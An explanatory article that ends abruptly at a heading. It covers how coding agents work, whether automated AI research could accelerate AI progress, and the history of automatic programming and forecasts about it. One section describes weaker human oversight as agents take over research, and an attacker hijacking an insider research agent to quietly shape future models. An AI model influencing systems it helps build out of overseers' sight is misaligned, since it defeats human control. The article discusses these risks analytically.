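# Early software engineering skill in AI and the automation of AI research

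## What does it mean for coding to arrive early?

Automated AI research is the use of artificial intelligence to develop better artificial intelligence. In the mid-1960s the computer scientist I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines smarter than people design still smarter machines. The idea became a practical matter in the 2020s, when language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, turned out to be unusually good at writing software. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review of 48 studies, estimates that AI went from completing fragments of code to working alone across a whole codebase in roughly three years.

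AI researchers spend much of their time on code, so some of them, and some AI policy writers, expect automated AI research to be among the first dangerous capabilities that AI systems develop. That expectation depends on several claims, some much better supported than others.

### Language models and coding agents

A language model is a program that continues text. *How coding agents work*, by the programmer Simon Willison, gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". The software turns the text into integers, called tokens, which stand for words or pieces of words. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and the cycle repeats. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Source code is also text,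 so a model trained on enough of it can continue a description of a function by writing the function.

On its own, such a model only produces text. A coding agent is a language model inside a second piece of software, the harness, which carries out commands for the model. Willison's short definition, in *What is agentic engineering?*, is that agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent. For example, a user might report that a program prints the wrong date. The harness sends the model this complaint and a list of the tools it offers. The model's output is a request to open a file. The harness opens the file, appends its contents to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model. The next output requests an edit, and the one after that requests a run of the program's tests. If a test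 fails, the harness adds the error message to the text, and the model tries again. The loop ends when an output contains no request.

One job can take hundreds of these rounds. The model keeps no memory between them, so the harness has to resend the history each time and condense it when it grows too long. The same loop used to repair software works for any job in which a computer can carry out the actions and report the results, which includes much of AI research.

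### What AI research consists of

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making better AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Companies split this work between research scientists and research engineers, though the two jobs overlap in practice. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, scientists mostly form hypotheses, choose among them and interpret surprises, while engineers write the experiment's code, keep it running and debug it.

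*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, divides the work more finely, into over sixty tasks in six categories, with tasks as specific as watching a training run for signs of trouble. It scores each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch AI calls the scores subjective and the list a first attempt.

A small experiment shows how the kinds of work mix. The learning rate is a setting that controls how much each training step changes a model's internal numbers. Developers usually start it near zero and raise it gradually. Suppose a researcher suspects that a slower rise would produce a better model with the same computing power. The hours below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

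| What happens | Kind of work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pick this idea from a list of twenty | Judgement | 1 |
| Decide how large the test models should be, how many repeats to run, and what would count as an improvement | Judgement | 1 |
| Change the training program, check the change, prepare the runs | Coding | 6 |
| Train six small models side by side, three with the old recipe and three with the new | Waiting for computers | 24 |
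| Collect the results and plot them | Coding | 2 |
| Decide whether the difference exceeds chance, and whether it would survive in a model a thousand times larger | Judgement | 2 |

The whole process takes 36 hours, including 8 hours of coding. An agent that did the coding instantly would deliver the answer in 28 hours, about 1.3 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, if work that takes up a share *p* of the total time is done *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. This overall speedup never exceeds 1 / (1 − *p*), however large *s* is.

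But the researcher doesn't have to watch the computers for a day. The experiment now takes 4 hours of the researcher's time instead of 12, so one person could run three experiments with the effort that one used to take. Those three experiments would need three times the chips, though. In a laboratory whose chips were already busy around the clock, faster coding would mostly lengthen the queue of experiments waiting to run. So the same coding agent could be worth a factor of 3, a factor of 1.3 or very little, depending on what the laboratory is short of.

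Real tests of AI systems often leave out the parts of the work that the agent can't speed up. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accurately describes this as a miniature research loop, but people have already set the goal and the measure of success, which are two of the three judgement rows in the table.

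When AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Writers use the term for quite different degrees of self-improvement. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human involvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys a much wider range, from models that revise their own answers to systems that conduct AI research. Recursive self-improvement is already routine under the loose definition but has not happened under the strict one. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, finds no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

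### Three senses of "early"

Coding can be early relative to what people forecast. Checking this requires dated predictions made beforehand, and the result partly reflects the forecasters' judgment. People can also easily confuse surprise at how quickly AI learned to code with surprise that it did so before learning other skills. The researchers interviewed in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) already expected near-term automation to centre on coding, and they thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas. Anyone who held that view should not be surprised that coding came first, though the pace may still have surprised them.

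Coding can also be early relative to the same systems' other skills at the same date, rather than relative to forecasts. Anthropic reports that its models match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but fall well short of them at choosing goals. There are reasons to expect AI research as a whole to be automated earlier than most other work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the work is mostly digital, that it has many clear measures of success, that automating it would give a company a large competitive edge, and that AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff work.

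Finally, coding can be early relative to general intelligence: a machine can program at an expert level while it still can't do most of what people can do. This sense matters most for the order in which dangers arrive. If programming skill can be narrow, automated AI research can come before machine skill at biology, persuasion and military planning, and help to produce them. If only a generally intelligent machine could program well, all of these skills would arrive together.

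In the workshop that Toner and colleagues report, some participants found it self-evident that a system good enough to automate AI research would be good at many other things. Others expected such a system to need costly new data for each field, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before it could do much there.

### The argument in five steps

1. AI systems became good at software early.
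2. Much of AI research is software work.
3. That work limits the pace of AI progress.
4. Automating it therefore speeds up AI progress, perhaps in a loop.
5. So automated AI research is among the first dangerous capabilities.

Versions of this are common among people who build AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of these, 17 described a path from programming help through growing autonomy to scientific discovery. One, a scientist at a leading AI company, said that a model really good at coding "is almost already very good at ML [machine learning] R&D". That remark goes from coding to ML R&D without discussing steps 2 and 3.

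The claim about software skill would fail if high test scores did not carry over to working software, and Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark success sometimes brings no gain in real productivity. It would also fail if models had improved just as fast at other work, such as accounting, because their coding skill, even if good, would not have arrived early relative to their other skills.

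People tend to assert that AI research is mostly software work. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, openly assumes that much of AI research reduces to software engineering. An inventory of researchers' work could refute this if it showed that coding is a small part of the job or the least important part. Epoch AI suspects that existing tests miss much of the job, since adjusting a small model is different from running five projects at once with a million lines of code and no clear criterion of success.

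Step 3 is the easiest to overlook. An activity can fill most of the day without limiting how fast the work goes, as the waiting time in the table shows. Evidence against the claim would be a company whose engineers produce several times as much code as before while its models improve at the old rate, or research teams that have written their experiments but have no free chips to run them on. A laboratory with idle chips and a backlog of unwritten experiments would be strong evidence for it.

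Step 4 contains the modest claim that progress gets faster and the bolder claim that it keeps getting faster, because AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds AI systems that enlarge it again. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe this loop and four things that could stall it: ideas may get harder to find, computing power and data may run short, some tasks may resist automation, and some processes take time (a training run can last three months or more). If the automated share of the work kept rising while the measured pace of progress stayed flat, that would be evidence against even the modest claim.

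The bold claim is hard to test in advance. Toner and colleagues found that people on both sides could fit contrary evidence into their views. Someone who expects an explosion can see a task that AI can't do as the next to be automated, while someone who expects a plateau can say that each newly automated task was one of the easy ones. Evidence that agents fail at open-ended research doesn't settle the matter either. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports negative findings but concedes that acceleration may not depend on the skills it tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Even assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, they put the chance at only 18%.

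The last step would fail if other dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, arrived sooner. Developers' capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards, provide a partial record of the order in which these abilities arrive. The last step would also fail if systems that automate AI research stayed narrow and the faster progress they brought consisted mainly of better ways to do AI research.

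### Why an accelerant counts as a danger

A program that improves training recipes brings forward later AI systems, along with any dangers they carry, and leaves people less time to prepare, even though the improvement itself harms no one. Two researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, explain that judging risk requires a forecast of how capable AI will be, and that the forecast depends on whether progress is about to accelerate (METR, 2026).

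If everything sped up equally, the problem would be smaller, because defences would keep pace with threats. Chan, Winter and colleagues think this could happen in cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both largely digital. Keeping pace would be harder in biology, because although AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues worry that automating AI research may advance safety less than capability, because safety is harder to measure. They also allow that defensive tools, such as AI forecasting of attacks, could come first, and that the acceleration would then do good on balance.

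The second danger is weaker oversight, and it does not depend on the speed of progress. As agents take over research, people understand less about how the next system was built and have less chance to notice that something is wrong with it. But automated work can also be easier to inspect than human work, because agents leave extensive logs, though a person or another system still has to read them. Sarma and colleagues point out that a research agent inside a company has an insider's access to its code, data and models, so an attacker who took over the agent could quietly influence the systems it helps to build. Even if computing power capped the pace of progress, and step 3 failed, part of the danger would remain.

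Chan, Winter and colleagues also worry that such an acceleration could weaken the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another. These checks work only while no party can vastly out-think the others, and a company or state that alone had the acceleration might soon be able to do so.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share probably overstates how common the view is among researchers. The interviewers invited 182 people, some found by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and similar terms, and others through recommendations from earlier interviewees. People who think the idea far-fetched were less likely to be invited, and probably less likely to accept.

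## How did earlier researchers expect programming to be automated?

Since the 1940s, programmers have used "automatic programming" to mean having a machine produce a program from a higher-level description, but what counts as a higher-level description has kept changing. *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (Rich and Waters, 1992) describes the goal as a moving target because the term first referred to assemblers and compilers, which are no longer called automatic programming.

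### Compilers

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) describes the oldest paper he knows of on automating programming. It dates from the 1940s, when programmers punched holes in paper tape by hand. In it, Saul Gorn asked whether a programmer could write a short code such as CLA and have the computer punch the right holes. He concluded that this was feasible. A program that does this is now called an assembler.

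Even with assemblers, programmers had to spell out every small operation of the machine. Backus recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that programmers saw their work as a creative art that needed human inventiveness. According to Backus (1978), most of the larger "automatic programming" systems of the early 1950s made the real computer simulate an imaginary one with more convenient instructions.

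FORTRAN, which a team at IBM began in 1954, went further by letting scientists write a formula such as A = B × C + D. The compiler would work out the instructions to fetch B, multiply it by C, add D and store the result. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) hoped that IBM's 704 computer could "code problems for itself" as well as human coders did, but without their errors. Preparing a problem made up about two-thirds of the cost of solving it, so by Amdahl's law even a perfect compiler could make the whole job at most about three times cheaper.

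In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, the economist Herbert Simon suggested that the programming occupation might die out as computers came to program themselves. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, traces the essay's reasoning to comparative advantage, the principle that people and machines each end up with the work they do relatively well. Compilers did take over most of what the FORTRAN team meant by coding, yet the occupation grew for decades. Rich and Waters explain this growth by arguing that demand for software is extremely elastic, so when programs become cheaper to write, people ask for much larger ones.

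*Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, an early text from the research institute SRI, pointed out that people using a high-level language and its compiler still had to construct their own algorithms. It predicted that computers would inevitably take over this chore too.

### Proving that a program exists

In 1969 Cordell Green, and separately Richard Waldinger and Richard Lee, tried to have the computer work out the method as well. The user would state what the answer must look like, and the computer would find a way to get it using a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs. Generating a program that meets a given specification is called program synthesis.

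Manna and Waldinger (1978) gave the method a general form in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*. A specification describes the required output *z* by a relation *R* that it must have to the input *a* whenever *a* satisfies a condition *P*. The system then tries to prove that for every *a* satisfying *P*, there is some *z* for which *R*(*a*, *z*) holds.

Take a program that finds the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*. The specification is:

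find *z* such that *z* ≥ *a*, and *z* ≥ *b*, and (*z* = *a* or *z* = *b*)

The theorem is that such a *z* exists for any two numbers. A proof could go like this:

1. For any two numbers, either *a* ≥ *b* or *a* < *b*.
2. Suppose *a* ≥ *b*, and try *z* = *a*. Then *z* ≥ *a* because every number is at least as large as itself, *z* ≥ *b* by supposition, and *z* equals one of the two inputs.
3. Suppose *a* < *b*, and try *z* = *b*. All three conditions hold for the same reasons.
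4. So a suitable *z* exists in every case.

The proof already contains the program, which returns *a* if *a* ≥ *b* and *b* otherwise. The cases in step 1 become the program's test, and the values tried in steps 2 and 3 become its outputs. When a program has to repeat something, the proof uses mathematical induction, which becomes a function that calls itself.

The proof has to be constructive, meaning that it shows how to find *z*. A proof that the absence of any *z* would lead to a contradiction would also establish the theorem, but it would contain no method to extract.

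A program obtained this way comes with a proof that it meets its specification, which a language model does not offer. But the specification has to include every condition that matters. If the user forgets the third condition in the example, the system may return |*a*| + |*b*|, which is at least as large as both numbers. Even with a correct specification, the system may produce a program that is too slow to be useful. Lecture slides from Tallinn University of Technology (2017) specify sorting by requiring that the output be in order and be a rearrangement of the input. A program that tries every arrangement until it finds an ordered one meets both conditions, but a list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements. Rich and Waters note that nothing in the proof process favours even a reasonably efficient program.

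Earlier researchers also considered the search for a proof an obstacle. At each step, a theorem prover can apply many rules to many facts. If ten moves were possible each time, there would be 10²⁰ ways to take twenty steps, and provers had no good method for picking out the promising ones. Many systems therefore relied on hints from the user, but Rich and Waters observe that people who want to avoid programming probably also want to avoid theorem proving.

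Specifications were also hard to write. Rich and Waters wrote one for a small function that reads an octal (base-eight) number from a string of characters. It took two sentences in English but several lines of dense symbols in logic, and they admitted that it was far from obvious that the symbols defined the right value.

### Giving the machine a programmer's knowledge

Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s tried to give computers the knowledge that human programmers use. Programmers remember how similar programs work and know something about what the new program is for, and they rarely prove that a program exists before they write it.

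Barstow had studied software in the oil industry that interprets measurements from wells. In *A Perspective on Automatic Programming*, he concluded that knowledge of the field in question was at least as important as logic or knowledge of programming. An example in Rich and Waters shows why. When a company needs a new accounting system, a manager makes a vague request, an accountant turns it into detailed requirements, a systems analyst turns those into a technical specification, and a programmer writes the code. The analyst has to understand a lot of accounting, and even the programmer needs some, so the process never relies on someone who knows only accounting briefing someone who knows only programming.

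Balzer (1985), in *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming*, widened the definition of the problem beyond building a compiler for high-level specifications. An automatic programming system also needed a way to get the specification from people, a way to check that it was what they intended, and an interactive way to translate it into something a compiler could handle.

In *Automatic Programming*, Rich and Waters (1988) thought that a system could be usable by non-programmers, work in any subject area, or need no human help, but that no system could yet do all three. They were criticizing what they called the "cocktail party" description of the field, in which a user who knows nothing about programming writes a brief requirement and a system that knows nothing about the user's business returns an efficient program. Researchers each gave up one of the three goals. Designers of very high-level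 languages gave up use by non-programmers, and designers of program generators for a single subject area gave up generality. Rich and Waters gave up full automation in the Programmer's Apprentice, their project at MIT, which was meant to assist a human programmer.

Rich and Waters also argued that no requirement could ever be complete, using a cash machine as their example. A requirement that the customer inserts a card, enters a password, chooses an account and receives money leaves out the layout of every screen, the protection of stored passwords against fraud inside the bank, and what to do about each possible error in the machine, the communication lines or the central computer. A human programmer fills these gaps by making a good-faith effort to do what the customer would want, and they argued that an automatic system would have to do the same.

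To do this, the system would need to hold a conversation with the user. In a dialogue they imagined, the system warns that the octal number might be too large to store, and the user tells it to return −1 in that case. Later the user asks it to accept negative numbers, and the system replies that −1 could now mean either an error or a real answer. They expected future systems to be more like vacuum cleaners than self-cleaning ovens. Using one would be much faster than working by hand, but a person would still have to operate it.

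Getting the knowledge into the machine was slow. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, noted that this required experts who could explain why they did things and an efficient way to turn their explanations into rules. The Programmer's Apprentice also depended on programmers recording the reasons for their design choices. *Towards a Programmers Apprentice Again*, a later look back at the project, calls this burdensome and often thankless because it interrupts the work.

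### The sceptics

Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on military aircraft, resigned in 1985 from a panel advising the US government on its planned missile defence system. Some people hoped that automatic programming would produce the system's software. In one of the essays he submitted with his resignation, Parnas replied that the term had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. He argued that if a specification describes an algorithm, writing it is programming, and if it describes only the desired result, the generated program is usually far too slow. He added that nobody had the information to write a trustworthy specification for missile defence, since an enemy could change its weapons and decoys on the day of the attack.

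Brooks objected less to the term and asked how much there was to gain. He divided the difficulty of software into essence and accident. The essential part is working out the concepts: what data the program holds, how the pieces relate, and what should happen in each case. The accidental part is expressing those concepts in a language a machine can run. Most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, but these languages had achieved it by removing accidental work, so there was less of it left to remove.

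The rest of his argument applies Amdahl's law again. Eliminating accidental work could give a tenfold gain only if that work took up at least nine-tenths of the time, and Brooks doubted that it did. He based this judgement on experience and did not measure the share. He also thought the hardest part of building software was deciding precisely what to build, because clients don't know what they want until they have tried a version of it.

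Dijkstra (1979), in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, attacked the hope that people could simply instruct computers in English. If someone asks a computer to delete accounts that are closed or unpaid and more than a year old, it is unclear whether the age limit applies to the closed accounts. An English speaker may not notice the ambiguity, whereas a programming language has rules that settle it. Dijkstra thought the great virtue of formal notation was that it rules out kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary speech. He pointed to the history of mathematics, where symbols let schoolchildren do what had once taken genius. He also warned that moving work from the person to the machine might not reduce the person's work, because communication between them would take more effort.

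### Which objections language models have answered

Language models have resolved half of Parnas's dilemma. A user can ask for a sorted list without describing how to sort, and the model will normally produce an efficient method because its training code contains many. His definition still holds in the sense that English could be called the next higher-level language. His point about missile defence also holds, because no model can supply facts about an enemy's decoys that nobody has.

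Rich and Waters believed general-purpose automatic programming would need expertise in every field, and they saw no hint that AI was close to having it. They also considered conversation in ordinary English far beyond AI. Both judgements were reasonable at the time but are now out of date. Language models learned a broad, if uneven, knowledge of accounting, banking and much else from text, so researchers no longer had to extract it from experts one rule at a time. This fits another conclusion of the 1988 article, that the benefits of automatic programming came almost entirely from reusing knowledge.

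Dijkstra suspected that machines programmable in ordinary language would be as hard to make as to use. They took another four decades to make, but millions of people now use them without much difficulty. His case for formal notation has held up better, because a coding agent still translates the English request into a programming language, where the compiler and tests catch many of the agent's mistakes. They can't catch a misunderstanding of the request itself, such as a wrong guess about which accounts the user wanted to delete.

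Brooks's argument is harder to judge. His prediction covered only the decade after 1986, so language models could not refute it. But a language-model agent that chooses data structures, designs a program's parts and tests whether they fit together is doing work that he classed as essential, not accidental. It also makes trial versions easier to build, and Brooks recommended rapid prototyping as a way to find out what clients want.

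Aalto University's *Automated Software Engineering*, a course text written when models could resolve only some reported software issues, calls full automation a myth for two reasons. The first is that programming is not a mechanical sequence of steps. This objection is much weaker now that agents revise their work in response to errors. The second is that developers learn what the customer needs by working in the customer's field. This objection still holds, because somebody has to look at the prototype and say what is wrong with it.

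The difficulty Brooks described may matter less in AI research than in accounting, because a researcher can often state the goal as a number, such as reaching the same error rate with less computing power. But deciding which of twenty ideas should get that computing power is closer to the difficulty he meant.

### Programs from examples

Users can also avoid writing a specification by supplying a few inputs with the right outputs and having the computer look for a program that fits them. Researchers had tried this since the 1970s, but Rich and Waters judged it to be of only theoretical interest outside narrow fields. They gave the examples 132 → 90, 42 → 34 and 56 → 46. The rule is to convert the first number from base eight to decimal, which takes some insight to see, and the examples don't show what the program should do with a plus sign or a letter.

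The larger problem is the number of possible programs. Suppose a spreadsheet has a column of full names, and the user types "A. Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace". A program that shortens names this way could have five steps: take the first letter, add a full stop and a space, find the space in the original name, take everything after it, and join the two pieces. If the language has 20 possible operations, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, five-step sequences. The table is based on a computer that tests a million programs a second.

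| Steps in the program | Possible programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | under a hundredth of a second |
| 5 | 3.2 million | about 3 seconds |
| 10 | 10 trillion | about 4 months |
| 15 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | about a million years |

Each extra step multiplies the work by 20, so a computer 20 times as fast could search programs only one step longer in the same time. Many of the programs that fit the examples will still be wrong. "Take everything after the first space" and "take everything after the last space" both work for Ada Lovelace, but they give different answers for Mary Ann Evans.

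Sketch, which Armando Solar-Lezama developed in the 2000s, shrinks the search by having the programmer write most of the program and leave holes in it. Suppose the programmer writes *x* × ? and requires the result to equal *x* + *x*. The system starts with a test input, say *x* = 0. Any number works for that input, so the system might try 5. A checker then looks for an input for which 5 fails and finds *x* = 1, where *x* × 5 is 5 but *x* + *x* is 2. The system adds this input to its tests and tries again, and now only 2 works. The same loop can fill many holes at once, provided a person has written the rest of the program.

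Sumit Gulwani's FlashFill, which Microsoft built into Excel in 2013, restricts the language instead. It handles little besides rearranging text. For each piece of the output, it works out which parts of the input it could have come from. It stores these possibilities in a compact form that many candidate programs share, so it never has to list the programs individually. It then ranks them and offers the most plausible. FlashFill brought program synthesis to ordinary office workers, but in the sort of narrow field that Rich and Waters had made an exception for.

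*A Linguistic Approach to Automatic Programming* (1989), a doctoral thesis, proposed treating programming as language generation. According to its abstract, research on automatic programming and research on language generation had had very little to do with each other.

DeepCoder, which Matej Balog and colleagues presented in 2017, added a neural network to the search. The network used the examples to estimate which operations the program was likely to contain, and the search tried those first. If such a network could correctly narrow 20 operations to 5, a ten-step search would fall from about four months to about ten seconds, though a twenty-step search would still take three years. DeepCoder made the search roughly ten or more times faster, but on programs of no more than about five steps, comparable to the simplest problems on programming competition sites. The researchers trained it on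 programs that a computer had generated in a small language made for the purpose, whereas Codex and its successors would learn from code that people had written.

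## Was programming thought to need general intelligence?

At least one AI researcher said outright that a machine could not program without general intelligence. Others made narrower claims that are easy to mistake for this one. Some expected a machine to become an expert programmer before it could match people at most other things.

A problem that only a generally intelligent machine could solve is usually called "AI-complete". Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete", which computer scientists apply to a large family of problems. Each of these problems can be translated into the others, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy tried to make "AI-complete" equally precise, using translations of this kind and starting from the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

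Under a definition like this, programming is AI-complete almost automatically. If people can write a program that passes the Turing test, then a machine that could write every program people can write could write that one too. But this argument applies only to the hardest programs, so we can't infer from it how much intelligence it takes to write an ordinary one, such as a payroll system.

Mathematical limits on program synthesis apply to people as much as machines, so they can't show that programming needs a human kind of intelligence. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, Richard Statman proved in 1979 that it is very hard even to decide whether a certain tiny formal language contains any program of a given type, meaning one that takes in and returns the right kinds of data. In the worst cases, the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the question.

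### Who said it, and in what form

The plainest statement of this view is in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*, an unsigned blog post from late 2009, almost certainly by J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who was then the institute's president. He called programming "AI-complete" and about the hardest thing humans can do, and added that the average person can hardly program at all. Taken literally, this makes programming harder than AI-complete, since a machine with an average person's general intelligence still couldn't do it.

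Hall gave two reasons. The first came from one of his mentors, who had written his doctoral thesis on Psi, an automatic programming project at Stanford. The mentor thought such projects failed because nobody could build the part that understood English requests without first solving general AI. The second reason would apply even to a machine that understood English perfectly. Hall accepted that computers could handle the bookkeeping in programming, but he thought the hard part was inventing new concepts and understanding whatever the program deals with, such as a bank or a chemical reaction.

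Rich and Waters came close to the same view in saying that a general-purpose system would need expertise in every field. But they thought that fully automatic programming for non-programmers was already feasible in a narrow enough field, so programming as such did not need general intelligence. Simon (1986), in *Whether Software Engineering Needs to be Artificially Intelligent*, identified turning an informal problem into a formal one as the step that people could do and compilers could not.

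Others thought that humans were poor programmers. In a Stanford talk posted on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro concluded that "software should not be written by people". Programmers often have to decide how to store data long before they know how the program will run, and a tiny change in what the customer wants can force them to rebuild everything. If programming is hard mainly because human minds are badly suited to it, a machine might master it sooner than tasks that people find easy.

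These individual opinions don't show what most AI researchers of the time believed. The earliest good evidence on that is a 2016 survey, discussed below.

### Good put general ability first

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion begins when machines design better machines, but he did not expect skill at design to come before other skills.

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, said only that a machine that was "good enough" could start designing a better one. Good (1962) described how engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, "the baby Newton". They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

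Good's best-known version of the argument assumes general intelligence by definition. *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines. The inference is sound, but it can't show how early design skill would appear, because the machine already has every other intellectual skill by definition. A machine that surpassed people at machine design and little else might set off the same process, but Good's argument doesn't cover that case.

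Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He believed that its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. The field that produced language models had learned something from the brain, but developers did not have to explain human thought before training the models.

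### Yudkowsky put programming earlier

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, gave programming a much more central role. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed reaching smarter-than-human intelligence by building a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. According to LessWrong's *Seed AI*, such a program would probably start with minimal intelligence and reach the human level by rewriting its own source code many times.

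A program like that has to be good with code, so Yudkowsky wanted its builders to give it a special sense for code. He called this a codic cortex, after the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that it would notice small features of code, then larger ones, much as vision does with a scene. The rest of the mind would turn goals into designs. Human programmers lack this sense, and he compared them to blind painters who put down one pixel at a time. He concluded that an AI with a codic cortex might beat people at programming without first reaching human-level general intelligence.

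But he thought an AI would need some general intelligence first, then become superhuman at programming, and then at everything else. Around 2002 he wrote that self-improvement would be a consequence of having a seed AI, not an easy way to get one. An unintelligent program that rewrote itself would soon run out of improvements it could find, as an optimising compiler does. He also saw no reason to expect an AI to have a humanlike balance of skills.

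In one of the intermediate stages he described, the AI has taken over a significant part of the work, but the creativity of human programmers still drives nearly all the progress. This is close to how AI companies now describe their coding agents, which write a great deal of code for people who choose the research goals.

In a 2009 post, Hall responded to the idea of a codic cortex by arguing that humans were already improving exponentially at programming, by inventing languages and ideas. He had punched his first 10,000 lines of code into paper cards, and a few lines could now do the work of a whole box of cards. To improve on this, he argued, an AI would have to outdo a whole sector of very clever people, each a specialist in one of the thousands of techniques that go into an AI. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, had already noted that attempts to build a system that improves itself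 indefinitely had failed for half a century, and that the hope of doing so had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy".

One of Hall's arguments turned out to be wrong. He reasoned that humans would have to write any AI that could program, and so would first have to work out how programming works. Instead, developers trained language models to predict code, and the models learned to program without anyone supplying a theory of programming.

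This also counts against Yudkowsky's design, since nobody built a sense for code into language models. They may have developed something similar, but if so, they did it while learning from text of all kinds. The order he proposed has held up better than the mechanism.

### Forecasts that can be checked

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability of automation for 702 occupations. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to score the rest by how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one needs. The estimates were 48% for computer programmers, 13% for developers of systems software and 4.2% for developers of applications. In the American job classification they used, programmers mostly write code to a specification,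 while developers also design the software.

Frey and Osborne's probabilities are hard to score by date. They wrote that the high-risk occupations might be automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", which runs to 2033, and no single outcome can prove a probability of 48% right or wrong. They also asked whether computers could do a job, so the survival of programming as an occupation doesn't refute them. Their ranking is easier to judge. They gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance of automation, more than twenty times the figure for application developers, yet software development became one of the first professions in which AI did a large share of the work. The gap between programmers and developers also looks too wide, because a coding agent can take a loose request, choose a design and write the code in one session.

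In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, received 352 responses to a survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results. One question was when AI would be able to write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort", a standard method of sorting a list. The median answer was about eight years, or roughly 2024. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. So the typical respondent expected simple programming decades before general intelligence, and can't have thought that it was AI-complete. But quicksort takes only a few lines, so we can't infer much from the answer about what they thought of larger programs.

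The milestone required a system to write quicksort given only a definition of a sorted list and a few examples of lists being sorted by quicksort. Language models could write quicksort by 2021, but they had seen the finished program many times in their training text, so strictly judged they didn't meet this condition. If their output is counted anyway, the forecast date was slightly too late. Almost nobody has had a reason to run the stricter test.

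The survey also asked when machines could fully automate four occupations. AI researcher came last, at around the end of the century, after truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon. This conflicts with the forecast that machines would do every task better than people by 2061, since those tasks include AI research. Respondents gave much later dates when asked about jobs than when asked about tasks, so the forecast for AI researchers is weak evidence of what they expected, and its date is still decades away.

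The 2,778 respondents to the 2023 edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI could build a payment processing site from scratch without help, and that it could download and fine-tune a language model by itself. Coding agents can already do simple versions of both. Whether the first milestone has been reached depends on how secure and complete the site has to be, since a payment system that works in a demonstration may still lose money to fraud. The forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, which still put general intelligence about two decades after the coding milestones.

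### Ten thousand lines without a bug

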